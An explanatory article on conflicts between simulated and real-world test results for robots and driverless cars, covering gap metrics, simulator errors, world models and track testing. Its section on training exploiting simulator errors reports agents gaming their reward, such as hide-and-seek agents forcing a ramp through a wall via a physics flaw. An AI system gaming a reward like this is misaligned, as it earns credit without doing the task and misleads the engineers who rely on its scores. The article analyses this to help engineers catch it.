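# When Simulation and Real-World Evidence Conflict in Autonomous Systems

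## What it means for simulation and reality to conflict

An autonomous system is a machine, such as a warehouse robot, a drone or a driverless car, that acts on its sensor readings without a person steering it. Its policy is the rule, often a trained neural network, that turns those readings into actions. Engineers usually train and test a policy first in a simulator, a program that computes how the machine and its surroundings would change from moment to moment. They run physical trials later, and the results sometimes conflict with the simulation. For example, a robot hand that gripped a part reliably in simulation may drop it on the bench, or a car that stopped in time in the simulated test may hit the dummy on the track.

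### Why developers simulate at all

Researchers train robots in simulation partly because of cost. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, points out that physical data collection needs hardware and people and is hard to automate, while a modern simulator can run thousands of robots at once, faster than real time. A simulated experiment can also be repeated more exactly than a physical one. Policies trained in simulation have beaten human champions at drone racing.

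For driverless cars there is a further reason, which is arithmetic. Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the RAND Corporation, calculated how far a fleet would have to drive to show that it kills no more people per mile than human drivers do. If $R$ is the probability of driving one mile without a fatality, then $n$ miles without a single one give confidence

$$C = 1 - R^n, \qquad \text{so} \qquad n = \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln R}.$$

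US traffic killed 1.09 people per 100 million miles in 2013, which makes $R$ about 0.999999989. For 95% confidence, $n$ comes to 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the fatality rate to within 20%, rather than just bounding it, would take 8.8 billion miles and about 400 years. (Injuries and ordinary crashes are far more common, and a few million miles can say something useful about those.)

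Fleets have grown a lot since 2016. Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026, almost exactly the RAND figure. But the RAND figure assumes no deaths, and *Data*, a 2026 article on the Arizona news site tucson.com, reports that in September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car, fell into the road and died after another car hit him. It is arguable whether that death should count against the Waymo, though the human benchmark counts every death regardless of fault. If it does count, Kalra and Paddock's more general formula for imperfect vehicles raises the requirement to roughly 435 million miles. Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles parcourus* notes that the company still lacks the mileage to isolate fatal crashes in its statistics.

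Those miles also came after release, too late to help a developer decide whether to release. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026), a review of 235 studies, notes that a change to the software can require fresh evidence. It also notes the ethical problem that road tests expose bystanders to the failures they are meant to find. A simulator can repeat a scenario in which a child runs out from behind a parked van ten thousand times without endangering anyone.

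### Closed loops, and how much of a test is real

The European Union's Regulation 2022/1426 on automated vehicles distinguishes closed-loop testing, where simulated objects respond to the system's actions, from open-loop testing, where they don't because the system is given, for example, a recording of traffic. The difference matters because driving errors compound. If the system brakes late in a closed-loop simulation, the next camera image shows the obstacle closer than it should be, whereas in an open-loop test the recording continues unchanged. Lambertenghi and colleagues cite studies in which the two kinds of testing identified different inputs as causes of failure.

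Developers also replace simulated parts with physical ones as a project matures. The usual ladder runs as follows.

| Level | What is real | What is simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Model-in-the-loop | Nothing yet; even the driving logic is a model | Everything |
| Software-in-the-loop | The executable driving code, on ordinary computers | The vehicle, its sensors and its surroundings |
| Hardware-in-the-loop | The final software on the final hardware of one sub-system, such as an electronic control unit | The signals going into and out of that hardware |
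| Vehicle-in-the-loop | A whole vehicle, on a test bed or a track | Some or all of its surroundings |
| Proving ground | The vehicle and a track closed to traffic | Other road users, where dummies or artificial sensor signals stand in for them |

These descriptions follow the regulation's 2022 wording and Lambertenghi's review. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the regulation, including several of its definitions. Driver-in-the-loop testing is a separate case because it puts a person in a driving simulator to study how people and the automation interact.

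Lambertenghi and colleagues warn that the labels do not specify which components are real, and propose listing six separately: the scenario (road and weather), the other actors, perception, localization, actuation, and the control computer with its software. For example, two systems in their review both drive a real vehicle. Sim-on-Wheels surrounds the vehicle with virtual traffic but uses its real sensors, while AD-VILS feeds it simulated perception. Of the two, only Sim-on-Wheels could reveal a fault in how a physical sensor detects a real road.

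### The reality gap and the performance gap

People often speak of "the gap" between simulation and reality as if it were one quantity. Aljalbout and colleagues separate two. The reality gap is a difference between environments, and it has nothing to do with how well any policy performs. They divide most of it into a dynamics part and a perception part:

$$G_{\text{dyn}} = \mathbb{E}_{(s,a)\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(T_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\,\|\,T_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s,a)\big)\Big]$$

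$$G_{\text{perc}} = \mathbb{E}_{s\sim\text{real}}\Big[D\big(O_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid s)\,\|\,O_{\text{real}}(\cdot\mid s)\big)\Big]$$

$s$ is the state of the world, meaning where everything is and how it is moving, and $a$ is an action. The transition model $T(\cdot\mid s,a)$ gives the probability of each possible next state after that action. The observation model $O(\cdot\mid s)$ gives the probability of each possible sensor reading in that state. $D$ is any measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, and $\mathbb{E}$ averages over the situations the real system encounters. The subscripts show which world each model describes.

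The performance gap belongs to one particular policy, written $\pi$. Its expected performance in an environment is

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t}\gamma^{t}\,R(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $t$ counts time steps, $a_t$ is the action that the policy selects from its observations so far, $R$ is the reward for taking that action in state $s_t$, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. For a task that the machine simply passes or fails, $J$ can just be the success rate. The performance gap is then

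$$G_{\text{perf}} = |J_{\text{sim}}(\pi) - J_{\text{real}}(\pi)|.$$

A conflict between simulation and reality is meaningful only if both use the same measure of performance. *A Survey of Sim-to-Real Methods in RL* (2025) therefore requires developers to calibrate the performance metric and apply it identically to both. *Physical AI* (2026) lists cases where this goes wrong in practice because the simulator's test for success is faulty and passes episodes that fail in reality.

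Terminology also varies across the literature. *Provable Sim-to-real Transfer in Continuous Domain with Partial Observations* (2022) uses "sim-to-real gap" for the difference in real-world value between a policy and the best possible policy. A policy that is equally mediocre in simulation and in reality has a large gap by this definition, but a performance gap of zero.

The performance gap can be small even when the reality gap is large. Aljalbout and colleagues say that a perfect copy of the world is neither achievable nor necessary, because a policy can be robust to the differences. For example, if the simulated car is 200 kilograms too light, a steering policy that corrects its course many times a second may still hold its lane as well on the road as in simulation. In a degenerate case, a policy that never moves the robot has a performance gap of zero however bad the simulator is, because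 it fails every task in both worlds.

More worryingly, a small error in a simulator can reverse the outcome of a test. Suppose a car travelling at 15 metres per second brakes at full force for an obstacle 16.6 metres ahead. Its stopping distance is $v^2/(2\mu g)$, where $v$ is its speed, $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction between tyre and road, and $g$ is gravitational acceleration. In the simulator, $\mu$ is 0.70 and the car stops after 16.4 metres. On the real road, $\mu$ is 0.68, so the car needs 16.9 metres and hits the obstacle. An error of 3% in one parameter therefore changes the success rate on this test from 100% in simulation to zero in reality.

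The size of the performance gap therefore depends on the choice of tests as well as on the simulator. If the test designers spread the obstacle's distance evenly between 10 and 40 metres, simulation and reality would give different outcomes in fewer than 2% of cases. The performance gap can also grow because small numerical errors accumulate over a long task, and because some physical processes are chaotic, so that a tiny difference at the start becomes a large one. Training can make things worse, because a policy may score well in simulation by exploiting the simulator's mistakes. The reality gap is an average over real situations, so it can stay small even when the simulator is badly wrong in a few rare ones that decide the outcome.

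Measuring the reality gap more precisely does not by itself tell a developer which test results to trust. Lambertenghi and colleagues reviewed 235 studies, of which only 61 reported metrics from more than one of the relevant families (sensor correspondence, driving behaviour, vehicle dynamics and safety outcomes). The reviewers caution that even using more than one family does not establish which discrepancies change a test's verdict.

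### False confidence and spurious failure

Because the performance gap is an absolute value, it doesn't show whether simulation overestimates or underestimates real performance. Because it compares averages, it can also conceal disagreements on individual tests. Suppose engineers run 100 paired tests, each once in simulation and once on the physical machine. The policy fails ten tests in simulation and ten on the machine, with no test failing in both. The success rate is 90% in each setting and the performance gap is zero, even though 20 of the 100 pairs disagree.

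Ten of those disagreements are cases of false confidence: a simulated pass where the physical system fails. The other ten are spurious failures: simulated failures that do not occur on the physical system. (Lambertenghi and colleagues call a spurious failure a "false alarm", but that term also describes a needless warning from monitoring software on a running machine, which is a separate problem.)

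False confidence lets a defect reach the physical machine, where the first sign of it may be damage or an injury. A spurious failure wastes engineering effort on an artefact of the simulator. It may also make a car jerky or slow in traffic, if the team retrains it to brake for dangers that don't exist.

Spurious failures are also easier to find than cases of false confidence. Engineers routinely investigate failures, and physically rerunning a failed simulation will expose a spurious one. They have no reason to look further at a simulated pass, so a team that reruns only its simulated failures on the track will never discover a case of false confidence.

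### Three forms of conflict

In the simplest form of conflict, one physical run contradicts the simulation of the same test, as in the braking example above. This gives engineers a specific case to investigate, but a single mismatch may be a fluke. Lambertenghi and colleagues note that some simulators give different outcomes when engineers run the same test twice, and no two physical runs are exactly the same. Repeating both the simulated and physical runs a few times is a sensible first step.

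Simulated and physical failure rates can conflict even when no test case was run in both settings. Suppose a policy fails 2% of its simulated tests and one of 20 physical tests. The physical rate of 5% looks much worse, but a policy with a true failure rate of 2% would fail at least once in 20 tests about a third of the time. Three failures in 20 would be stronger evidence of a conflict, because the chance of that is below 1%. With enough tests, a conflict between rates is harder to attribute to chance, though it does not show which simulated results were wrong.

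A conflict can also arise in operation, when a live observation contradicts one of the model's assumptions. The simulator's friction coefficient of 0.70 implies that the car can decelerate at about 6.9 m/s². If the car brakes on a wet street and its sensors measure 3.9 m/s², the assumption does not hold there, and neither does any safety conclusion that depended on it. This conflict can arise before anything has failed, and there may be no simulated run to compare with. The machine has to respond while it is moving, whereas a team comparing test results can take weeks.

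None of these conflicts shows whether the simulation or the physical evidence is wrong. Often the simulation is wrong, but physical evidence can also contain errors. In the braking example, the simulator's friction of 0.70 could be correct if the car's speed sensor read 15.0 metres per second when the true speed was 15.2. The car would then need 16.8 metres to stop and would still hit the obstacle. Lowering the simulated friction in response would introduce an error into a sound model.

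A bad sensor can also make the simulation wrong, because engineers fit simulator parameters to physical measurements. For this reason, the EU regulation treats sensor uncertainty, bias and sampling rate as sources of error in the model. If the same faulty speed sensor supplied data for both the friction estimate and the track test, the simulation and the test could agree and both be wrong.

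## Why simulated and physical results diverge

A simulator can be wrong because a quantity in it has the wrong value or because its builders left out a mechanism. For example, a car travelling at 10 metres per second stops in $v^2/(2\mu g)$, or 6.4 metres if the simulated road has a friction coefficient of 0.8. If the real road is wet and has a coefficient of 0.4, the real car needs 12.7 metres. If the real brakes also respond 0.2 seconds after the command, a delay the simulator leaves out, the car travels another 2 metres before braking and stops after 14.7 metres.

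Now put an obstacle 13.5 metres ahead of the car.

| Friction | Brake delay | Stopping distance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | None | 6.4 m | Stops |
| 0.8 | 0.2 s | 8.4 m | Stops |
| 0.4 | None | 12.7 m | Stops |
| 0.4 | 0.2 s | 14.7 m | Hits the obstacle at about 3 m/s |

If an engineer corrects only the friction or only the delay, the simulated car still stops in time, so neither error alone explains the collision.

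### Contact, parameters and time steps

Contact between objects is one of the hardest things to simulate. Real surfaces deform under pressure, friction varies with sliding speed, and an object can switch between sticking, slipping and lifting off. Aljalbout and colleagues explain that simulators simplify contact to stay fast. A simulator may reduce a contact to a few points or replace a detailed shape with a few simple blocks. A policy that learned to grip under these assumptions may let a real object slip. *Closing the Reality Gap* (2026), a study of a dexterous robot hand, adds that policies trained with simplified contact fail to make good use of touch.

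Contact errors can also cause spurious failures. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) traced one kind to a constant in PhysX, a widely used physics engine (the part of a simulator that computes motion and collisions). In one simulated test, a policy placed a can in a basket and let go, and the can shot out at 22 metres per second. PhysX had calculated a deep overlap between the can and the basket's thin wall, although the two were not touching, and had pushed them apart within a single 4-millisecond step. The false overlap came from the constant, which sets the threshold below which PhysX treats a triangle as having no area when it computes distances.

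The researchers replayed recorded episodes, changing only one solver setting, to confirm that the engine and not the policy had determined the outcome. On five tasks that involve thin-walled containers, 40 of one policy's 44 failures contained a false contact of this kind. When they lowered the threshold and ran 100 new episodes, the policy succeeded in 98, up from 89, so the threshold had accounted for most of its failures. This test compared two versions of a simulator, not a simulator and a robot, but the ranking of five models in the repaired engine was also consistent with their ranking on a real robot.

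Zhou and colleagues also tried a cruder, less successful repair that limited how fast the engine separates overlapping objects. With the limit on throughout, the policy's success at placing an object in a basket fell from 87.5% to 50%, presumably because the limit also weakened contacts that the task needs.

A simulator with sound equations still gives wrong results if its parameters are wrong. Mass, friction and inertia can be hard to measure, and a policy trained with the wrong values may overshoot or undershoot its target. Individual machines also differ. In *Physical Atari* (2026), policies trained for six hours to play Atari video games on one robot did worse in all six games when run on a second robot built to the same design. In Pong, the second robot moved the paddle in the right direction but kept narrowly missing the ball. The experiment didn't use a simulator, which suggests that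 even a simulator fitted perfectly to one robot would be slightly inaccurate for another.

Simulators advance time in steps, which introduces error. An object dropped from rest falls 4.91 metres in one second. The simplest simulation method, which updates the position using the speed at the start of each step, gives 4.86 metres with 10-millisecond steps. Smaller steps or better methods reduce the error but take more computing time. A controller that is stable in simulation can also become unstable on the robot if it runs at a different frequency there.

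### Batteries, heat and wear

Simulations usually leave out the ways a robot changes as it works. Its motors warm up, its gears loosen and its parts bend under load. The torque a motor can produce depends on the battery's voltage, which drops under heavy load and varies with temperature and age. Aljalbout and colleagues point out that simulators rarely model this, so a robot working near its limits may have less torque available than its policy was trained with. A drone, for example, might fail to pull out of a dive that it managed easily in simulation.

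Wear can change a robot during an experiment. The robot in *The Open Ant* (2026) gradually wore holes in its feet while learning to move. A simulator that matched the robot at the start would not match it at the end.

### Cameras, lidar and noise

Simulated sensors tend to produce cleaner data than real ones. The omissions in this table come from Aljalbout's survey, and the last column gives an example of what each can cause.

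| Sensor | What simplified simulators often omit | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | Lens flare, colour fringing, and the row-by-row exposure that makes fast objects look slanted | The policy does not recognise an object |
| Depth camera | Interference from ambient light, and missing readings beside the edges of objects | The robot reaches for a surface that isn't there |
| Lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses | The widening of the beam, and weak reflections from some materials and angles | An obstacle appears late or not at all |
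| Satellite positioning and motion sensors | Signals that bounce off buildings, and slow drift | The vehicle misjudges its own position |

Many simulators add random noise of a fixed size to each sensor reading. Real noise depends on things like distance, temperature and surface, and an error in one reading often persists into the next. Persistent errors matter because software commonly averages readings. Averaging 25 readings with independent errors of about 10 centimetres reduces the error to about 2 centimetres, but if all 25 share the same 10-centimetre error, the average is also off by 10 centimetres.

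Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025), in *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, isolated how much perception contributes to one conflict between simulated and physical results. They drove a small model car around an indoor track with one obstacle on a bend and another just after it. The car's software detected obstacles with a depth sensor, planned a path around them and followed it. The simulated car passed all eight of its runs, while the real car failed four of eight, crashing twice and leaving the track twice.

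The researchers then bypassed the detector and gave the planner the true positions of the obstacles. The real and simulated cars both passed all eight runs, and their measure of the distance between the simulated and real paths fell from 1.37 metres to 0.25. This is good evidence that the simulator's idealised sensing had hidden the failures, though the experiment was small. If perception made no difference, there would still be about a 4% chance that all four failures fell among the eight runs with the detector.

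The same simulator also had large steering errors. Given identical commands, the real car turned left with a radius of 1.79 metres, and the simulated car's radius was 0.81 metres smaller. These errors caused no failures once the planner had accurate obstacle positions, presumably because the software kept correcting the car's course.

Whether simulation overstated or understated real-world performance also depended on the driving policy. On the same track, the team tested a neural network that had learned to steer from real camera images. It passed all five physical runs but failed all five simulated ones, even though the same simulator had given false confidence about another driving policy. In a different room, the network failed all three physical runs but passed all three simulated ones.

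### From command to motion

Most simulators assume that a motor delivers the commanded torque at once. Real motors take time to respond, and gears have some play in them. The robot's movements can therefore be late or jerky, especially at high speed. *Actuator Reality Shaping for Zero-Shot Sim-to-Real Robot Learning* (2026) expresses part of the mismatch in a single joint as

$$\Delta P(s) = \frac{I_{\text{sim}}\,s + D}{J_{\text{real}}\,s + d_{\text{real}}} - 1,$$

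where $I_{\text{sim}}$ and $J_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real inertia, $D$ and $d_{\text{real}}$ are the simulated and real damping, and $s$ is a frequency variable that is large for rapid movements. (Friction and outside loads come on top of this.) For very slow movements the inertia terms vanish and only the damping matters, while for very rapid ones only the inertia matters. An engineer who compares the two arms only in slow movements could therefore see good agreement while the simulated inertia is badly wrong.

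The robot manufacturer's software, which is often closed-source, may also smooth the policy's commands or limit how fast they change before they reach the motor. The motor's electronics round commands to coarse steps, so very small commands may have no effect, causing fine movements to fail. Simulators seldom include this software or the rounding.

Simulators tend to assume perfect communication. On a real robot, messages can arrive late or not at all, and many robots slow to a halt when messages stop arriving. Engineers add other safety mechanisms, such as virtual walls that a robot's arm may not cross. A policy trained without these mechanisms may keep commanding movements that they block.

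Static friction in a joint, which a motor must overcome before the joint moves, can determine whether a policy works. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Impact of Static Friction on Sim2Real in Robotic Reinforcement Learning*, using Saturn Lite, a 32-kilogram six-legged robot. Static friction in its lower leg joints was 0.98% of the motor's maximum torque, partly because of waterproof seals, compared with 0.13% on Go1, a common four-legged robot. They first trained a policy with randomly varied inertia, damping and motor strength but no static friction. The physical robot could walk backward but fell when it walked forward. After they added static friction to the training, with values between zero and 1.2 times the measured level, the robot walked steadily and climbed stairs.

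Hu and colleagues also tested the policies in a second simulator, where the one trained without static friction did best. A team that relied on this check would have chosen the policy that falls over on the physical robot. The physical comparison was qualitative, used one robot and reported no success rates, and the wide range of friction values used in training may have made the policy trained with static friction more robust in general. Still, the result suggests that leaving out static friction can matter a great deal, even when it is less than 1% of a motor's peak torque.

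### People, traffic and missing situations

Simulated people generally follow a set path or react by a simple rule, and a policy can come to depend on that rule. If simulated drivers always brake for a merging car, for example, a policy may learn to merge into gaps that are too small.

Recordings of real traffic only partly solve this, because the recorded drivers can't react to the car under test. Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems*, give the example of a left turn across oncoming traffic, where the other drivers' reactions depend on whether the car waits, creeps forward or accelerates. They also argue that actions that each look acceptable can together cause harm. A slightly assertive merge may cause no collision but still set off a chain of hard braking further back, which a test would miss if it ended when the merge did.

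Some situations are missing from the simulator. If nobody included a mattress on the motorway, a million simulated miles provide no evidence of how the vehicle would handle one, however accurate the physics. Ma and colleagues note that better probability estimates cannot recover a hazard that the model does not represent. Paired tests won't reveal it either, because there is no simulated test to repeat. Developers have to learn of such situations from other sources, such as road experience.

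### Training exploits the errors

During training, an optimiser adjusts a policy to earn more reward, whether the reward comes from good behaviour or from behaviour that is rewarded only because of a mistake in the simulator.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a well-known case in which two teams of simulated agents learned to play hide-and-seek among movable boxes and ramps. The hiders learned to push a ramp into a corner at just the angle that made the physics engine force it through the wall, out of the seekers' reach. The seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to get past the hiders' forts. Something similar can happen with robots. *The Open Ant* reports that a policy in early experiments learned a behaviour that scored highly in simulation but that the physical robot could not reproduce.

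The simulator errors that training exploits often occur in conditions where nobody checked the model. *All You Need Is Low Fidelity* (2026) describes a robotic fish trained in a simple model of water. The model did not distinguish a large, slow stroke of the tail from a small, fast flutter, and training without constraints produced a policy that used the flutter, although the researchers had never fitted the model to such movements. They restricted the movements before running a policy on the physical robot, so they don't know how badly the flutter would have done. According to the review *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations* (2021), researchers suggested as early as 2010 that the best solutions in simulation often depend on whatever the simulator models poorly.

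Choosing the policy with the highest simulated score also makes results diverge, even when the simulator overestimates as often as it underestimates. Suppose engineers compare ten policies that would each succeed 80% of the time in reality, and the simulator scores each one 10 points too high or too low with equal chance. Each score is right on average, but the chance that at least one of the ten is too high is 99.9%. The engineers will therefore almost always choose a policy that scores 90% in simulation and succeeds 80% of the time in reality. Running that policy again in the same simulator won't help, because the error will be the same.

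Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call this the simulation optimisation bias and define it as

$$b = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{\theta}\hat{J}_n(\theta)\Big] - \max_{\theta}\,\mathbb{E}\big[J(\theta,\xi)\big] \;\ge\; 0.$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the policy's adjustable parameters, and $\xi$ for physical properties such as mass and friction. $J(\theta,\xi)$ is the policy's performance in a world with those properties, and $\hat{J}_n(\theta)$ is its average performance over $n$ randomly drawn simulated worlds. The first term is the expected sample score of whichever policy scores best in the sample. The second is the best true average performance that any policy could achieve. The sample score is too high because the optimiser can fit the policy to the peculiarities of those $n$ worlds. The expected bias does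 not grow, and generally shrinks, as $n$ increases.

The result assumes that the real world comes from the same distribution as the simulated ones. If the simulator consistently makes the task harder than it is, as PhysX did with thin-walled baskets, the chosen policy may do better in reality than in simulation. Optimisation raises simulated scores relative to real ones, but it doesn't make every simulated score too high. Engineers can reduce the problem by fitting the simulator to measurements (system identification), learning a correction for its remaining errors (a residual model) or varying its properties during training (domain randomisation). The section on repair covers all three methods.

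### How small errors grow

A simulator computes each state from the one before, so an error in one step carries into the next. *Chunk-wise Model-based Policy Optimization* (2026) proves a limit on the result. Suppose that the simulated and real systems start in the same state and receive the same actions, and that each simulated step introduces an error of at most $\epsilon$. Let $L$ be the largest factor by which the real system can multiply a difference between two states in one step. After $k$ steps, the error is at most

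$$\epsilon\,(1 + L + L^2 + \dots + L^{k-1}).$$

With an error of 1 millimetre per step over 50 steps, the total stays below 10 millimetres if $L$ is 0.9, because differences shrink. The total can reach 50 millimetres if $L$ is 1, and 1.16 metres if $L$ is 1.1. These are upper limits, and the actual error may be much smaller. *Beyond Myopic World Models* (2026) points out that $L$ is usually above 1 when a robot handles objects. This is plausible because a millimetre's difference in a push can decide whether a mug stays on the table or falls off.

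The proof also fixes the actions in advance, whereas a policy in a closed loop keeps reacting to what it observes. This can help, as with the steering policy that holds its lane even though the simulated car is too light, but it can also compound errors. *Physical AI* describes how an early mistake takes a robot into a situation its training examples didn't cover, where its next action is worse, and so on. Delay is a common cause, because a late steering correction can push the car too far the other way, and the next correction then has to be larger.

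### Errors in learned world models

Some developers now replace the physics engine with a world model, which predicts future observations, usually as video, from the robot's actions. It learns from recordings rather than from hand-written equations, and nothing in it necessarily prevents an object from vanishing. The survey *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) lists predictions in which objects pass through one another, jump from place to place or disappear, which researchers call hallucinations. Each predicted image also becomes an input to the next prediction, so errors compound as they do in other simulators. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) describes this compounding as especially serious in scenes with a lot of contact.

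When a world model shows a robot completing a task that it actually failed, the error is more dangerous than a vanishing cup because it looks plausible. *DreamTrue* (2026) measured how often this happens. The researchers took 240 action sequences from four robot policies on three two-armed tasks, had world models predict the resulting videos, and asked people to judge whether each video showed a success. For the baseline model, the predicted success rate was roughly $0.919x + 0.087$, where $x$ is the rate in the reference simulation. A policy that never succeeds would therefore appear to succeed almost 9% of the time, while a very good policy would get about the right score. The excess came from videos in which a failed grasp turned into a completed task. The researchers' own model reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points.

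This experiment used RoboTwin 2.0 as its reference rather than a physical robot. Zhou and colleagues found false contacts in the same benchmark, so some of the world model's apparent errors could in principle be errors in the physics engine. However, the false contacts were mostly confined to tasks with thin-walled containers.

A world model can predict a policy's average success rate well and still miss the conditions under which the policy fails. *WorldFailBench* (2026) tested seven world models and found such weaknesses even in the one that best tracked success rates. In one example, moving a basket made the policy's success rate collapse in the reference environment, but the model kept predicting success. Someone using that model to decide how far the basket could safely move would get the wrong answer.

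Automatic grading can add another error. *RoboWorld* (2026) used a vision-language model, which can answer questions about images, to grade predicted videos. In some cases, the model graded videos as successes or near-successes even though almost nothing in them had moved.

If developers then train a policy inside the world model, the policy can also learn to exploit these errors, because a hallucinated success earns the same reward as a real one. *HaWMPO* (2026) addresses this by estimating how reliable each predicted sequence is and giving doubtful ones less weight in training. How well this works depends on the estimate, which comes from another learned model.

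## Repeating simulated tests on a physical system

The most direct way to catch a simulator's errors is to run paired tests, repeating simulated cases on the physical machine. For a driverless car, the physical tests usually take place on a closed track, with dummies in place of people. Track time is expensive, so a team has to pick a handful of cases from the thousands it can simulate. It also has to reproduce them closely enough to attribute a different result to the simulator rather than to a mismatch in the setup.

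### From simulator to track

Fremont, Kim and colleagues ran an early experiment of this kind with a full-size car, reported in *Formal Scenario-Based Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The car used Apollo, open-source driving software from the Chinese company Baidu. The team built a digital twin, or simulated copy, of part of the GoMentum Station test site in California from lidar scans and photographs of its streets.

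1. They specified a scenario. The car turns right at an intersection while a pedestrian crosses, hesitates partway and walks on. Three numbers could vary: when the pedestrian starts (7 to 15 seconds after the car), how far he walks before hesitating (4 to 7 metres) and how long he hesitates (1 to 3 seconds).
2. They defined failure. A run was unsafe if the centre of the car ever came within 2.5 metres of the centre of the pedestrian. The front bumper is 2.1 metres from the car's centre.
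3. They searched the scenario in simulation. A program drew 1,294 combinations of the three numbers and simulated each one. About 2% were unsafe, and they followed no simple pattern that a few hand-picked tests would have revealed.
4. They selected seven cases for the track. Two had failed in simulation, three were "marginal" (they had passed, but similar cases had failed) and two were robustly safe, with only passes around them. The team left out some other failures because the track equipment could not easily stage them.
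5. They reproduced the cases on the track, where a motor pulled a pedestrian dummy across the road on a platform. The equipment could not start the dummy automatically at the right moment, so someone triggered it by hand when a countdown ended.
6. They compared the recordings with the simulations.

Setting up took about eight people half a day, and some 25 runs took another half day.

### What happened on the track

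The team reported 23 runs. The distances below are the closest that the car came to the pedestrian, measured between their centres.

| Case | Simulated | On the track, from closest to farthest | Unsafe track runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing 1 | 2.23 m | 2.06, 2.24, 4.02, 6.19 m | 2 of 4 |
| Failing 2 | 1.91 m | 1.58, 2.24, 2.44, 3.24 m | 3 of 4 |
| Marginal 1 | 4.05 m | 7.20, 7.89 m | 0 of 2 |
| Marginal 2 | 4.78 m | 3.40, 8.01, 8.05, 8.48, 14.38 m | 0 of 5 |
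| Marginal 3 | 5.85 m | 1.94, 5.73, 6.36 m | 1 of 3 |
| Safe 1 | 5.45 m | 2.79, 7.85, 8.50 m | 0 of 3 |
| Safe 2 | 5.95 m | 6.36, 9.00 m | 0 of 2 |

Five of the eight runs of simulated failures were unsafe, and in one of them the car hit the dummy. Of the 15 runs of simulated passes, 14 were safe, or 93.3%. (The paper's introduction gives these as percentages of test cases, but they are percentages of runs.)

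The exception was the third marginal case, a clear instance of false confidence. The car stayed 5.85 metres from the pedestrian in simulation but came within 1.94 metres on the first track run. The risk was not visible from the simulated distance alone, which was larger than in one of the robustly safe cases. The team had a reason to test this case only because similar ones had failed in simulation.

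The simulated verdicts had some predictive value. If they had had none, there would have been a less than 1% chance of at least five of the six unsafe runs falling among those eight. But the rates are very uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 24% to 91% for the five out of eight runs, and 68% to almost 100% for the 14 out of 15. Even these intervals are too narrow, because they treat repeats of one case as independent tests, and the eight runs covered only two cases. The team also picked the cases for contrast, so neither rate shows how often the simulator was right across all 1,294.

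### How repeats limit what a test can detect

In five runs of the second marginal case that were intended to be identical, the car's closest distance ranged from 3.4 to 14.4 metres. Some of this variation probably came from the hand-triggered dummy and small errors in the car's starting position, and some came from the software. When Fremont and colleagues repeated a simulation with identical inputs, the car took a slightly different path each time. The simulator is deterministic, so the differences must have come from Apollo or its connection to the simulator.

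Variation between repeats sets the smallest gap that a paired test can detect. If $n$ runs have an average $\bar{x}$ and a standard deviation $s$, the 95% confidence interval for the true average is

$$\bar{x} \pm t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}},$$

where $t$ is about 2.8 for five runs and approaches 2 as the number grows. (This assumes that the results vary in a roughly bell-shaped way.) The five distances average 8.5 metres with a standard deviation of 3.9, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from 3.6 to 13.3 metres. The simulated distance of 4.8 metres lies inside that range. The simulator may be almost right about this case or wrong by 8 metres, and five runs can't tell which. Pinning the average down to within a metre would take about 60 runs, or 10 to 15 hours at the team's pace.

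Pass/fail results have the same problem. If a test fails with probability $p$ both in simulation and in reality, a single simulated run and a single physical run will still disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. For a test that fails half the time, as the first failing case did on the track, that probability is 50%. Engineers therefore need to know how often repeated runs disagree within each setting before they attribute a mismatch to the simulator.

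Few teams state their detection limit. *Lao Siji* (2026), a paper on adapting driving software to simulators built from recordings of real streets, states one for comparisons within simulation. It counts a difference in score as real only if it exceeds 0.034 for a policy trained once, or 0.020 for one trained three times with different random seeds. The formula predicts this decrease, since dividing 0.034 by $\sqrt{3}$ gives about 0.020.

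### Sensor signals, trajectories and verdicts

Engineers can compare simulation and reality at three levels: the signals the sensors produce, the trajectory the car follows, and whether the car passes the test. Agreement at one level does not guarantee agreement at the next.

Simulated sensor signals can closely match real ones without producing the same driving behaviour. A pedestrian 80 metres away might cover 2,000 of the 8 million pixels in a camera image. A simulated image could therefore match the real one in 99.9% of its pixels and still omit the pedestrian, in which case the car would not brake for them.

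Matching recorded driving closely also seems to be weak evidence that a planner will drive well when its actions affect what happens next. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) scored a range of planners on the average distance between their proposed paths and a recorded path (open-loop accuracy), and on how well they drove in a closed-loop simulator. The two scores had almost no correlation. Both came from recorded or simulated driving, so the result doesn't measure the gap between simulation and reality.

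Comparing trajectories requires a measure of distance between them, and the common measures differ in what they ignore. The Fréchet distance between two paths $P$ and $Q$ is

$$d_F(P,Q) = \min_{\alpha,\beta}\,\max_{t}\,\big\|P(\alpha(t)) - Q(\beta(t))\big\|,$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ can speed up or slow down progress along each path but never reverse it. It gives the largest separation under the most favourable matching of points. Timing has no effect on it, so a car that drives exactly the right path two seconds late has a distance of zero, even if a pedestrian has stepped out in the meantime.

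Fremont and colleagues used two measures that account for timing. The Skorokhod distance also measures the worst-case error, but it counts being one second late throughout the drive as much as being one metre off at a single point. Normalised dynamic time warping averages the error over the whole drive, so being one metre off at a single point has almost no effect on the result.

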